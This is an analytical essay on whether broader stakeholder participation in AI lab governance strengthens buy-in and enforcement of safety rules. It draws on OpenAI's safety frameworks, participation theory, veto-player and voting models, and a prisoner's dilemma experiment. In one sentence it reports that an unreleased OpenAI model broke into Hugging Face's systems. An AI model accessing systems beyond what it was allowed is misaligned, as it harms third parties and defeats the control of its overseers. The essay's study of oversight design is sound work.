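# Breadth of stakeholder participation in AI lab governance and the enforcement of safety rules

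## What the claim says and who decides on safety at AI labs

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. A small group of founders, executives, directors and some technical staff write the rules for these tests, read the results and decide whether they are good enough. In the United States, they work largely without a regulator. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that the leading companies were building, with President Trump's blessing, a voluntary structure to govern themselves outside formal government monitoring. Under this kind of self-regulation, the companies both write and enforce the rules.

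A stakeholder is anyone who affects a lab's decisions or is affected by them, including investors, employees, customers, governments, outside experts and the public. Critics hold that leaving most of these people out of those decisions weakens safety rules. This argument contains two claims, though critics usually present it as one.

One view is that narrow control lowers buy-in, meaning people's willingness to accept and follow a rule without being forced, even when they dislike its result. People who had no say in a rule would see less reason to follow it. The other view is that narrow control lowers enforcement capacity, meaning the ability to detect a breach, stop the activity and impose a consequence against the wishes of those who gain from the breach. The people in a position to stop a breach may be the same people who profit from it.

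Support for a safety rule and enforcement of it don't always go together. In an invented example, a lab wants a rule that no model leaves its sealed test environment before passing a test for hacking skill. In one version, the lab spends a year writing the rule with engineers, customers, security researchers and a panel of ordinary citizens, and nearly all of them like the result. But only the launch team sees the test scores, and nobody else can hold up a launch. When a competitor announces a rival product, the launch team skips the test and no one finds out. In the other version, three managers write the rule in an afternoon, and the engineers complain for months that the test is badly designed. The rule still holds, because the test environment opens only with two keys and an inspector from outside the company has one of them.

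In practice, buy-in and enforcement are rarely fully separate. Buy-in makes enforcement easier because fewer people need watching, and engineers who think a test is foolish tend to find ways around it. The two are still different, and the political scientist Archon Fung draws this distinction in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006). He counts a policy as legitimate when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it, and treats effectiveness separately because an agency may be unable to carry out a decision that everyone regards as legitimate.

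The example is also loaded in one respect. The inspector is an outsider, so the resented rule did involve more people, though not in writing it. A safety rule has four stages: writing the rule, detecting breaches, deciding to stop, and imposing consequences. Participation can be broad at one stage and narrow at the next, so it matters where people take part. The buy-in claim is mostly about writing the rule, while the enforcement claim is mostly about the later stages.

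Chicago's 1994 police reform shows outsiders helping with detection. Residents of 280 police beats began meeting with their beat officers, and Fung credits these residents with watching parks, liquor stores and drug houses more closely and more often than a thinly spread police force could. Residents also helped set priorities, but the police kept the power to arrest.

### Who takes part, and with how much power

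Stakeholders can be present at a stage without having power there. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the classic treatment of this difference. Arnstein wrote it after advising the US housing department on involving residents in its programmes for poor neighbourhoods. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to "cure" them, and Arnstein did not count these as participation. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people can hear and speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. From partnership upwards, citizens bargain with those in charge, and under delegated power and citizen control they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

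Placation is the rung most easily mistaken for influence. Officials give a few hand-picked residents seats on a board but keep a majority, so they can outvote the residents on important decisions. Consultation can give residents even less influence. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished proposal to hundreds of residents, told them that attending counted as participation in planning, and then asked for a show of hands on whether they were in favour of a health clinic. Arnstein concluded that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She also acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and both the powerful and the powerless disagree among themselves.

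Fung thinks the ladder confuses measuring how much influence people have with judging that more is better. He replaces it with three separate dimensions. The first is who takes part, from expert administrators to the whole public. The second is how they communicate and decide, from listening in silence through bargaining and deliberation to the technical judgement of professionals. The third is how much authority they have, from merely learning something to giving advice, governing jointly with officials, or deciding outright.

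Two of these dimensions correspond to terms needed to discuss the evidence on AI labs, breadth and depth. Breadth of participation is the number of different stakeholder groups that take part in a decision, and depth is how much power they have, from being informed to holding a binding vote or veto. A survey of ten thousand paying customers is therefore narrower than a committee with one engineer, one customer, one regulator and one trade unionist, because the customers are all one group. Opening meetings to everyone does not guarantee breadth. Fung notes that such meetings tend to attract wealthier and better educated people, and he regards random selection as the best guarantee of a representative group.

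The depth a reform needs depends on its purpose. Fung thinks a well-run advisory forum can be enough when officials have misjudged public opinion. When an arrangement benefits the people who control it, he finds that they typically ignore advice and that participants need direct authority. The enforcement claim concerns this second kind of case. If he is right, adding advisers to an AI lab might well improve acceptance of its rules but do little to stop the lab from breaking them when that is profitable.

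### From test result to release

A safety framework is an AI lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

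OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its bar for harm is much lower than the older document's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the older document after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 text nevertheless sets out the steps in a release decision.

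When a new model may have reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on it and compile the results in a report. Outside testers join if OpenAI judges that the model warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. Who does the internal testing came into dispute in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

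Since then, outsiders have gained a somewhat larger role in this step. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Their first work concerns models in training and internal use. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Customers and the public have no part in the testing.

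The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence. If the model has crossed it, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends release, further checks or stronger protection. It may ask independent experts for an opinion but need not. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members, who serve for one year, and the chair. Other employees can request a summary of the results and can report suspected violations, but they have no vote.

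The group only recommends. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes what OpenAI calls "all final decisions", including the decision to accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which according to the text has no ability to "filibuster". On Arnstein's ladder the company's own safety experts would stand at about the rung of placation: they may advise, and someone else judges the advice. (She had poor city residents in mind, and senior staff surely have informal influence that her subjects lacked.)

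The board of directors is the last level of review. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the board's approval for a release, so a model is released unless the directors intervene. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named four members when the committee became independent: a professor of machine learning, the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leadership briefs them on the tests for major releases, so much of what they know comes from the people they oversee.

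Nobody outside OpenAI and its board has a vote at any point in this procedure. Governments and academics may help choose which dangers to track, where OpenAI thinks it appropriate. Investors have no formal role either, whatever influence their shares give them. OpenAI gives the least detail about the final stage, imposing consequences. It promises to investigate reported violations and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" against itself.

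By November 2026, the company had extended these checks to earlier points in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. According to the post, decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This is looser than the 2025 wording, under which the group reviews every release within the framework's scope, but the difference could just be loose drafting.

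### The case for many and the case for few

Rebecca Finlay, who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI, objects to heads of state and technology executives setting the terms of AI governance among themselves. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues that "AI will only go as far as trust takes it", and that trust depends on evidence which people everywhere can examine. Her argument is mainly about public acceptance. Her main precedent is civil aviation, where governments founded a common UN agency in 1944 and accident rates later fell steeply. This precedent supports wide participation less than it appears to, because the participants were states, which can ground aircraft. The fall in accidents could reflect the participants' power rather than their number.

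*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, makes an argument more closely related to enforcement. It argues that single countries struggle to impose effective limits on AI because the technology crosses borders, and that a framework centred on the United Nations should rest on broad consensus.

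Some lab leaders partly agree with the critics. In late 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company thinks society should decide how far to let these systems go. In terms of the four stages, the two men invite society to help write the rule but don't specify how it would be enforced, who would stop a lab that broke it, or what role governments might have.

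On the other side, Fung makes the general case for small expert bodies, although he supports participation. He writes that in some settings "a consultative role is more appropriate for members of the public" than control. Officials with the right training decide many technical questions, and few people volunteer for work that demands long hours and special knowledge. He sees participation as a complement to expertise, not a replacement for it.

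OpenAI's framework does not argue the point, but some of its provisions suggest the company's reasons. The bar on filibusters and the fast track for urgent risks both favour speed, and OpenAI says it is releasing models more often than ever. A panel that took months to convene would not make anyone safer. Limits on what employees and the public may see protect trade secrets and also keep dangerous details, such as instructions for a weapon, from spreading.

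Small groups of insiders have also made decisions against their companies' commercial interests. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, and InfoCom reports that the company said a pause hurt it competitively. This counts against the strongest form of the enforcement claim, that insiders never stop anything profitable, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so reliably. The pauses followed a serious incident that had already drawn public attention, and the people who ordered them were free to end them.

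### Why no direct test exists

The ideal test would randomly assign many AI labs to broad or narrow participation at a given stage of their safety rules. Researchers would then wait until the rules became burdensome to follow. To test the buy-in claim, they would measure how often people followed a rule when they thought no one was checking. To test the enforcement claim, they would need to know how many breaches occurred and what share were detected, stopped and punished.

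There are too few labs to test whether those with broader participation are more likely to keep their safety rules. VandeHei and Allen list six companies working on versions of self-government, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Suppose three of the six had broad participation and kept a rule that was expensive to follow, while the three with narrow participation broke it. There are 20 ways to divide six companies into two such groups of three, so even this perfect result would occur by chance one time in 20. A less clear result would prove very little.

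Researchers also can't randomly assign forms of governance to labs. Founders choose how to govern their companies, and a founder who cares strongly about safety may both invite outsiders in and obey the rules. Anyone comparing labs would then credit the outsiders with the effect of the founder's character. Comparing one lab before and after a reform is not much better, because reforms tend to follow accidents, which change many other things.

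Secrecy is perhaps the hardest obstacle, since outsiders cannot tell a rule that everyone obeys from one that someone breaks unnoticed. Labs may redact what they publish about their tests. Even the assessors now working inside OpenAI face limits. According to the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

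The evidence therefore has to come from experiments and other industries. Experimenters can assign participation at random, but mostly with small stakes and ordinary volunteers. Other industries have enough companies for statistical analysis and a few cases where a safety rule became very expensive, though their technologies changed more slowly. It would count against the buy-in claim if people followed imposed rules as readily as rules they had helped to make. It would count against the enforcement claim if bodies with narrow participation stopped profitable breaches as often as broad ones with the same formal powers.

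## Theoretical reasons for and against wider participation

Most theorists of participation studied settings other than AI, such as police forces, mountain pastures, factory inspection and the writing of constitutions. Their arguments apply to AI labs only if the premises also hold there, and in most cases at least one premise is doubtful.

### Fair procedures and willing obedience

The buy-in claim rests mainly on procedural justice, the theory that people judge a decision by the fairness of the process as well as by the result. According to Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, people regard an authority as legitimate if they believe that they could speak before the decision and that the decision-maker was neutral, respectful and well-intentioned. Legitimacy here means that people trust the authority and feel obliged to obey it. People who feel this obligation tend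 to follow rules they dislike, even when nobody is watching. Giving more people a say should therefore lead more of them to comply.

Tyler's research on the police illustrates the first step in this chain. People who called the police for help reported a bad outcome, such as an unsolved problem, about 30% of the time, but their view of the police depended mainly on how fairly officers handled the call.

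The theory matters most where compliance is hard to monitor, because threats only work when someone can detect a breach. Tyler and Mentovich add that surveillance can weaken people's own motives for obeying, which then makes more surveillance necessary. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI lab, so many safety rules may depend entirely on people's willingness to obey them.

But the people who must follow safety rules at an AI lab may not resemble the people in this research. Most of the studies concern individuals dealing with a police officer, a judge or a doctor, and much of the evidence is self-reported. In the first round of a Chicago survey, all 1,575 respondents said they had never taken an inexpensive item from a shop without paying. A launch team might have to choose between a safety test and billions of dollars, which would strain anyone's sense of obligation. Procedural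 justice also has weaker effects, or none, when people don't identify with the authority. An engineer may therefore care far less about how a panel of strangers treats her than about how her managers do.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the buy-in claim. The people who have to follow a lab's safety rules are mostly its staff and executives, so compliance should depend on whether they have a voice. Consulting the public could make the public more accepting of the lab, but that is different from getting staff and executives to comply. A small committee that listens to staff, explains its decisions and treats everyone alike would meet most of Tyler's criteria without giving anyone else a vote.

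### Rules made by the people who live with them

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had successfully shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, some of them for centuries, with communities that had failed. Two of her eight design principles for lasting arrangements concern participation in rule-making and enforcement. One is that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The other is that the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.

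In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. They voted on the rules themselves. A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows, and kept half the fine.

Ostrom argues that the users of a shared pasture can enforce their own rules without much help from a distant government. They know local conditions, so they write workable rules. They lose when others overuse the pasture, so they want the rules kept, and they see each other regularly, so monitoring takes little effort. In *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen propose a version for pollution control that keeps the government involved. Local groups choose how to meet their targets and report what they learn, and regulators use the reports to revise the standards.

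This argument assumes that rule-makers are harmed when someone breaks a rule and that they can detect it. A villager who overgrazes a shared pasture damages land she needs herself, and her neighbours can count her cows. By contrast, an AI lab that skips a safety test keeps the profit while most of the harm may fall on outsiders, and its rivals can't inspect its computers.

It also isn't clear who the "users" of AI safety would be. If they are the labs, Ostrom's two principles come close to describing self-regulation, because the monitors would answer to the companies they watch. If they are the public, the monitors would answer to the right people, but the public lacks the regular contact and local knowledge that made monitoring easy in Ostrom's cases.

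### A third seat against capture

Regulators need companies to cooperate, but cooperation can turn into capture, where a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it supervises. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) bases its case for wider participation on this problem. An inspector who visits the same firm for years and has some discretion can reward honesty with leniency, which benefits both sides. The same familiarity and discretion also make it easier for the firm to win the inspector over. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion or make one agency supervise several industries, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that these also damage cooperation.

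They propose keeping the relationship and adding a third party. Under tripartism, a public-interest group such as a union or an environmental organisation sees what the regulator sees, sits in on the negotiations, and can prosecute the firm if the regulator won't. The group may not need to attend. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations could staff only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked some of the others for drafts and minutes, which let them know that it might still join.

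Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded, to their surprise, that some capture is desirable. An agency that cares about a firm's interests is less tempted to be harsh with a firm that cooperates, so cooperation lasts longer. But the agency also becomes less willing to retaliate against a firm that cheats. A third party with the power to prosecute could retaliate instead.

The argument requires a public-interest group that is hard to capture and really represents the public. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

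Someone also has to choose which group participates. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties name their preferred groups in election platforms, or giving every citizen a voucher to fund a group of their choice. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article on collaborative regulation, reaches a less hopeful conclusion, that such schemes need at least local issues, groups willing to cooperate, and a way for the mainstream to exclude fringe groups. AI safety is hardly a local issue, and excluding fringe groups sacrifices some breadth to make participation work.

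### Promises that are hard to take back

If a lab can cancel a safety promise on its own, the promise offers little protection once keeping it goes against the lab's interests. One solution is to add a veto player, a person or body whose agreement the lab needs before it can change the rule. Economists call the result a credible commitment. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders trusted the English crown more after the revolution of 1688 because the king could no longer rewrite the terms of his loans without Parliament's consent.

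The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out when an extra veto player makes a difference, most fully in *Veto Players* (2002). Suppose a safety rule can have any strictness from 0 to 10, and everyone prefers a rule closer to their own ideal. A founder wants 3 and an outside trustee wants 7, and both must agree to any change. If the current rule is at 8, they will agree to weaken it. Giving a veto to a director who wants 4 changes nothing, because she would also vote to weaken the rule. Giving one to a safety body that wants 9 protects the rule, because any weakening would move it further from what that body wants.

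The commitment argument therefore holds only if the new veto player's interests differ from those of the existing ones. A founder who fills a board with people who share his views does not strengthen the lab's commitment. Someone must also be able to enforce the promise, because a veto over the wording of a rule has no effect on a launch team that ignores the rule.

Tsebelis's reasoning also supports one of the better arguments against wide participation, which is that veto players make a rule harder to update as well as harder to weaken. If the rule is at 4 and a new model turns out to be far more dangerous than expected, the trustee and the safety body may want to tighten the rule, but the founder can veto the change. This matters more in AI than in most fields, because a rule written for last year's models can be too weak for this year's.

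The effect of wider participation depends heavily on what happens when the veto players can't agree. If the old rule continues, deadlock favours whoever likes it. If the rule expires and the lab may not release anything until the parties renew it, deadlock favours caution. But if the lab may release freely once the rule expires, the founder has a reason to refuse every renewal.

### The advantages of a small group

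The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a safety rule is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people and costs five companies $20 million each. The public gains twice as much as the companies lose, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon at a hearing for $2, while each company would pay lobbyists almost $20 million to block the rule. A consultation open to everyone may therefore attract mainly the companies. Wansley (2019) makes the related point that business associations are the most important of the wealthy interest groups that repeatedly take part in American regulation.

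Olson's argument assumes that people weigh only their own material gains and that nobody pays them to organise. Charities, unions and consumer groups exist, often because a foundation or a government funds them. A funded seat of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite propose also avoids much of the recruiting problem. The argument is an odd defence of narrow control, because Olson explained why small groups are good at pursuing their own interests, which is what critics of AI labs worry about.

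Secrecy is one reason to keep a group small, since every extra person who reads the dangerous details in a test report could leak them. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 11% with 12 readers and 63% with 100. This only counts against wider participation if participants need the dangerous details. A panel could vote on whether a lab had completed the required tests without seeing instructions for making a pathogen. It would then have to trust whoever summarised the tests, so some of the reliance on a small group would remain.

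The argument from speed has some support from Buchanan and Tullock, who concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the effort of deciding were the only consideration. But the argument assumes that the decision has to be made during the emergency, which is doubtful. Stock exchanges halt trading at price levels they set in advance, so nobody has to assemble a committee while prices are falling. A lab could likewise let one person stop a model at once and involve more people in the slower decision to restart it.

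Outsiders also often lack the training that Fung has in mind when he defends small expert bodies. That alone doesn't justify excluding them, because how much risk to accept for how much benefit is only partly a technical question. But their lack of training makes them dependent on the people they are meant to check. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) describes policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data, information and cooperation as a weakness that sophisticated interest groups can exploit. Reiss (2012) is less worried about close ties, arguing that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question.

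### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock combined the costs of narrow and broad agreement in a single model in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a member of a group of N people considers how many of them, k, should have to agree before the group acts. She faces two kinds of cost:

- The external cost, E(k), is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her interests. It falls as k rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because she can then block anything that would hurt her.
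- The decision cost, D(k), is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with k, and very steeply near unanimity, because each member can then hold out for a better deal.

The best rule is the value of k that makes E(k) + D(k) as small as possible.

Suppose a group of 12 can act only when k members agree. The external cost, which falls on members who did not agree to a decision, is E = 100(1 − k/12)², and the cost of reaching agreement is D = 50(k/12)². These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI lab. The total cost is about 84 if any one member can act alone and 50 if all 12 must agree. It is lowest, at about 33, when eight must agree.

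Delay does more harm in an emergency. Suppose D rises to 200(k/12)² and E stays the same. The total cost is then lowest at k = 4, where it is about 67. Keeping the rule of eight would raise it to 100, which is worse than the roughly 85 from letting any single member act. A rule that suits normal conditions can therefore be worse in a crisis than almost no rule, and this is probably the strongest form of the argument for small groups.

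It depends, however, on holding E fixed. With E = a(1 − k/N)² and D = b(k/N)², the best k is N × a/(a + b), so for a given N it depends only on the ratio of a to b. An emergency at an AI lab could raise both the harm from a bad decision (a) and the harm from delay (b). If a rises from 100 to 1,000 while b rises from 50 to 200, the best k is 10, higher than in normal conditions. Emergencies favour small groups only if the harm from delay grows by a larger factor than the harm from a bad decision.

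The model also leaves out everyone outside the group. If all 12 members are executives, a unanimity rule protects those 12 executives, while everyone else bears the consequences of what they agree on. The voting rule determines how well each member can protect herself, but whose losses the group takes into account depends on how broad its membership is.

I would be wrong to read the model as a forecast of what founders will choose.

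Buchanan and Tullock assume that members can't predict which side of future decisions they will be on, which gives everyone a reason to want fair rules. That assumption doesn't fit a lab's founders, who know who will be chief executive. Buchanan and Tullock also concede that, on economic motives alone, a dominant group already in power would never choose to give others an equal part.

Buchanan and Tullock also expect people to want different rules for different decisions. In their zoning example, changing the permitted use of one plot may require the agreement of nearly all the neighbours, because the change could harm them greatly. By the same logic, a lab might let a few people fix a bug but require wide agreement before it weakens a safety threshold.

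### How many people should watch

Suppose m observers watch a lab, and each independently reports a breach with probability p. The probability that none reports it is (1 − p)^m, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 0.1, one observer reports 10% of breaches, three together report 27%, and four together report 34%.

Now suppose the lab gains 1 from a breach and keeps that gain even if someone reports it, but faces a penalty of 3 if reported. The breach is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection is below one third. The expected penalty is 0.81 with three observers, so the lab breaks the rule, and 1.03 with four, so it obeys. This is the most favourable case for the enforcement claim, because a single extra observer changes the lab's decision.

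The result depends on how much the lab stands to gain. If the gain doubles to 2, deterrence takes 11 observers. If it reaches 3, no number of observers is enough, because the penalty would not exceed the gain even if detection were certain. The lab must also believe that the penalty will follow. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite warn that firms take little notice of a maximum penalty that an agency lacks the political strength to impose. If the lab expects a report to lead to the penalty only half the time, deterrence again takes 11 observers, and if it expects no penalty at all, adding observers won't deter it.

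The least realistic assumption is that observers detect breaches independently, since observers of an AI lab often rely on the same company records. Suppose half of all breaches are missing from the records, so that no observer can detect them, and each observer catches 20% of the rest. Each still catches 10% overall, but four observers together now catch only 30%, which is too low to deter the lab from breaking the rule. Adding a fifth observer restores deterrence. If 70% of breaches are missing from the records, detection can never exceed 30%, however many people watch. A single observer with her own access to the computers could then be more useful than any number of people reading the company's reports.

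People may also try less hard when they expect someone else to do the work. Together, four observers who each catch 5% of breaches catch 18.5%, slightly less than two who each catch 10%. Rewards could offset this loss of effort. *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) describes arrangements in which a whistleblower, usually a senior insider, prosecutes the offence and claims 25% of the penalty. The official in Törbel had a similar incentive. If a reward raised one insider's chance of reporting a breach from 10% to 35%, that insider alone would deter it.

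### How many votes should stop a release

Someone still has to act on a reported breach or a bad test result. Suppose five people review a dangerous model and each independently votes to stop it with probability 0.3. If one vote is enough, the chance that they stop it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five must agree, it is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The voting rule therefore determines whether these reviewers are a fairly good safeguard or practically none. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) favour the first kind of rule in *Who Can Say No?* and compare it to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown.

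Making it easier to stop a model also makes it more likely that a safe one will be stopped, because reviewers sometimes object to safe models. The table gives the results for groups of five and nine reviewers if each votes to stop a safe model with probability 0.05.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous model stopped, 5 people | Dangerous model stopped, 9 people | Safe model stopped, 5 people | Safe model stopped, 9 people |
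|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 96% | 23% | 37% |
| A majority | 16% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| All | 0.2% | 0.002% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Whether the one-vote rule is worth its false stops depends on how common dangerous models are and how much damage they do. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, five reviewers under a one-vote rule let through about 1.7 of them and wrongly stop about 20 safe ones. Under majority rule they let through about 8.4 and wrongly stop almost none. The one-vote rule is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about three times as much harm as a false stop. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, it has to do more than about 33 times as much harm. A catastrophe that kills thousands of people seems to exceed that threshold easily, but a moderate harm might not.

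The table also shows why the effect of wider participation depends on the voting rule. Going from five reviewers to nine makes it more likely that a release is stopped if one vote is enough, and less likely if the group needs a majority or unanimity. Without knowing the voting rule, we can't tell whether adding reviewers would make releases safer. The effect also depends on the stage of enforcement at which people are added. Letting nine more people report breaches makes detection more likely, but requiring nine more people to approve a penalty makes it less likely to be imposed.

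The way a lab words the question can reverse the effect of requiring wide agreement. If all members must agree to release, any one of them can block the release, but if all must agree to stop, any one of them can prevent the stop. Buchanan and Tullock's external cost falls to zero at unanimity only where the danger comes from acting. When a release goes ahead unless someone intervenes, as under OpenAI's framework, requiring wide agreement to intervene makes the release harder to stop.

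These calculations again assume that reviewers judge independently. If five reviewers think exactly alike, the chance of stopping a dangerous model is 30% under every rule. People from different backgrounds are less likely to overlook the same danger, so when one vote is enough to stop a model, the variety of reviewers matters as well as their number. If stopping requires a unanimous vote, the same variety makes agreement rarer.

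### Proposals for binding shared control

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving stakeholders more authority over riskier uses of AI. It names seven groups: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. Low-risk uses would need only consultation, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, the groups would share formal authority, including veto rights and access to appeals.

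If each of the seven groups independently rejected 5% of safe systems, together they would block about 30%. That may be acceptable for the most dangerous systems, so it makes sense to reserve vetoes for high-risk uses. Vetoes over rule changes would be more troubling, since industry would hold one and could block any tightening. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they have limited means of compelling powerful companies to comply and no clear way to identify legitimate community representatives.

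Ofgem, the British energy regulator, faced the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. Its paper *Consumers, stakeholders and appeal mechanisms* (2009) considers letting customers or suppliers, rather than the regulator, approve network companies' investment plans. It asks who should have standing, who should exercise a veto or right of appeal on behalf of end users, and at what point. If these questions are hard for gas and electricity networks, whose customers can be identified from billing lists, they will be harder for AI, which could affect almost everyone.

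Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something narrower in membership and greater in depth. An independent supervisor would work inside each lab with the power to halt very large training runs, releases above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. All participating labs would pay into a common fund, so that no lab paid its own supervisor, and the person holding the stop would not report to the chief executive. The authors also want a named person behind every major decision, because responsibility can disappear inside a committee. (Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

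This design involves few people, but one of them is an outsider with a veto at the stage where it matters. It depends heavily on that person's judgement and courage. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also expect the supervisor to depend on the lab for access and expertise, and to hire people who have worked for labs or later will.

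Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with voluntary publication, then moving to a contract and finally to a law. The contract's stops would take effect only after a set number of labs had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind their rivals. They concede that the contract would be weakest when it was most needed, because a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. No voting rule in the contract can prevent that, so they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

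## Experiments on whether people follow rules they helped to make

The economist Pranab Bardhan reported in 2000 that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves. This fits the buy-in claim, but farmers who manage to agree on a rule may simply be more cooperative people. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by randomly choosing who gets a say.

### A vote on a fine

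Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, studied this question with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting (acting selfishly), whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round the computer paired every student with another member of the group, and both chose in secret whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, worth a dollar, and if both defected, each earned 40. A student who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. Over ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32% to 7%.

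Each group then voted on what was in effect a 12-point fine for defecting against a cooperator. With the fine, defecting against a cooperator earned 48 points, two fewer than cooperating with one. A student could then expect to earn more by cooperating, but only if she was at least 94% sure that her partner would cooperate too.

In 31 of the 69 groups, the computer ignored the votes and selected at random whether the fine would apply. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether they faced the fine, then played ten more rounds.

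This random override made it possible to compare students who had cast the same vote and faced the same payoffs, and who differed only in whether the group or the computer had made the decision. A comparison that ignores how students voted is misleading. In the first round after the vote, 72% of students cooperated where the group had chosen the fine and 50% where the computer had imposed it, but groups that chose the fine contained more people who had voted for it, and those people cooperated more under a fine wherever it came from. The table gives cooperation in that round among students who cast the same vote and faced the same payoffs, with the number of students in brackets.

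| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer withheld the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% (55) | 58% (33) | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
| Against the fine | 41% (17) | 42% (31) | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |

Among students who wanted the fine, having the group rather than the computer choose it raised cooperation by 24 percentage points. The estimated effect stayed between 20 and 32 points in all ten rounds, though it was not statistically significant in some of them. When there was no fine, whether the group or the computer had decided made no difference to these students' cooperation.

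Students who had voted against the fine were no more cooperative at first when their group had chosen it. They cooperated more for a few rounds in the middle, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but then the difference faded. These students are a harder test of the buy-in claim because buy-in includes following a rule one dislikes. The result gives the claim little support, but only 17 of these students were in groups that chose the fine, so it isn't strong evidence against the claim either.

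Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this difference to the fine itself, a quarter to having chosen it, and the rest to the kind of people who choose fines.

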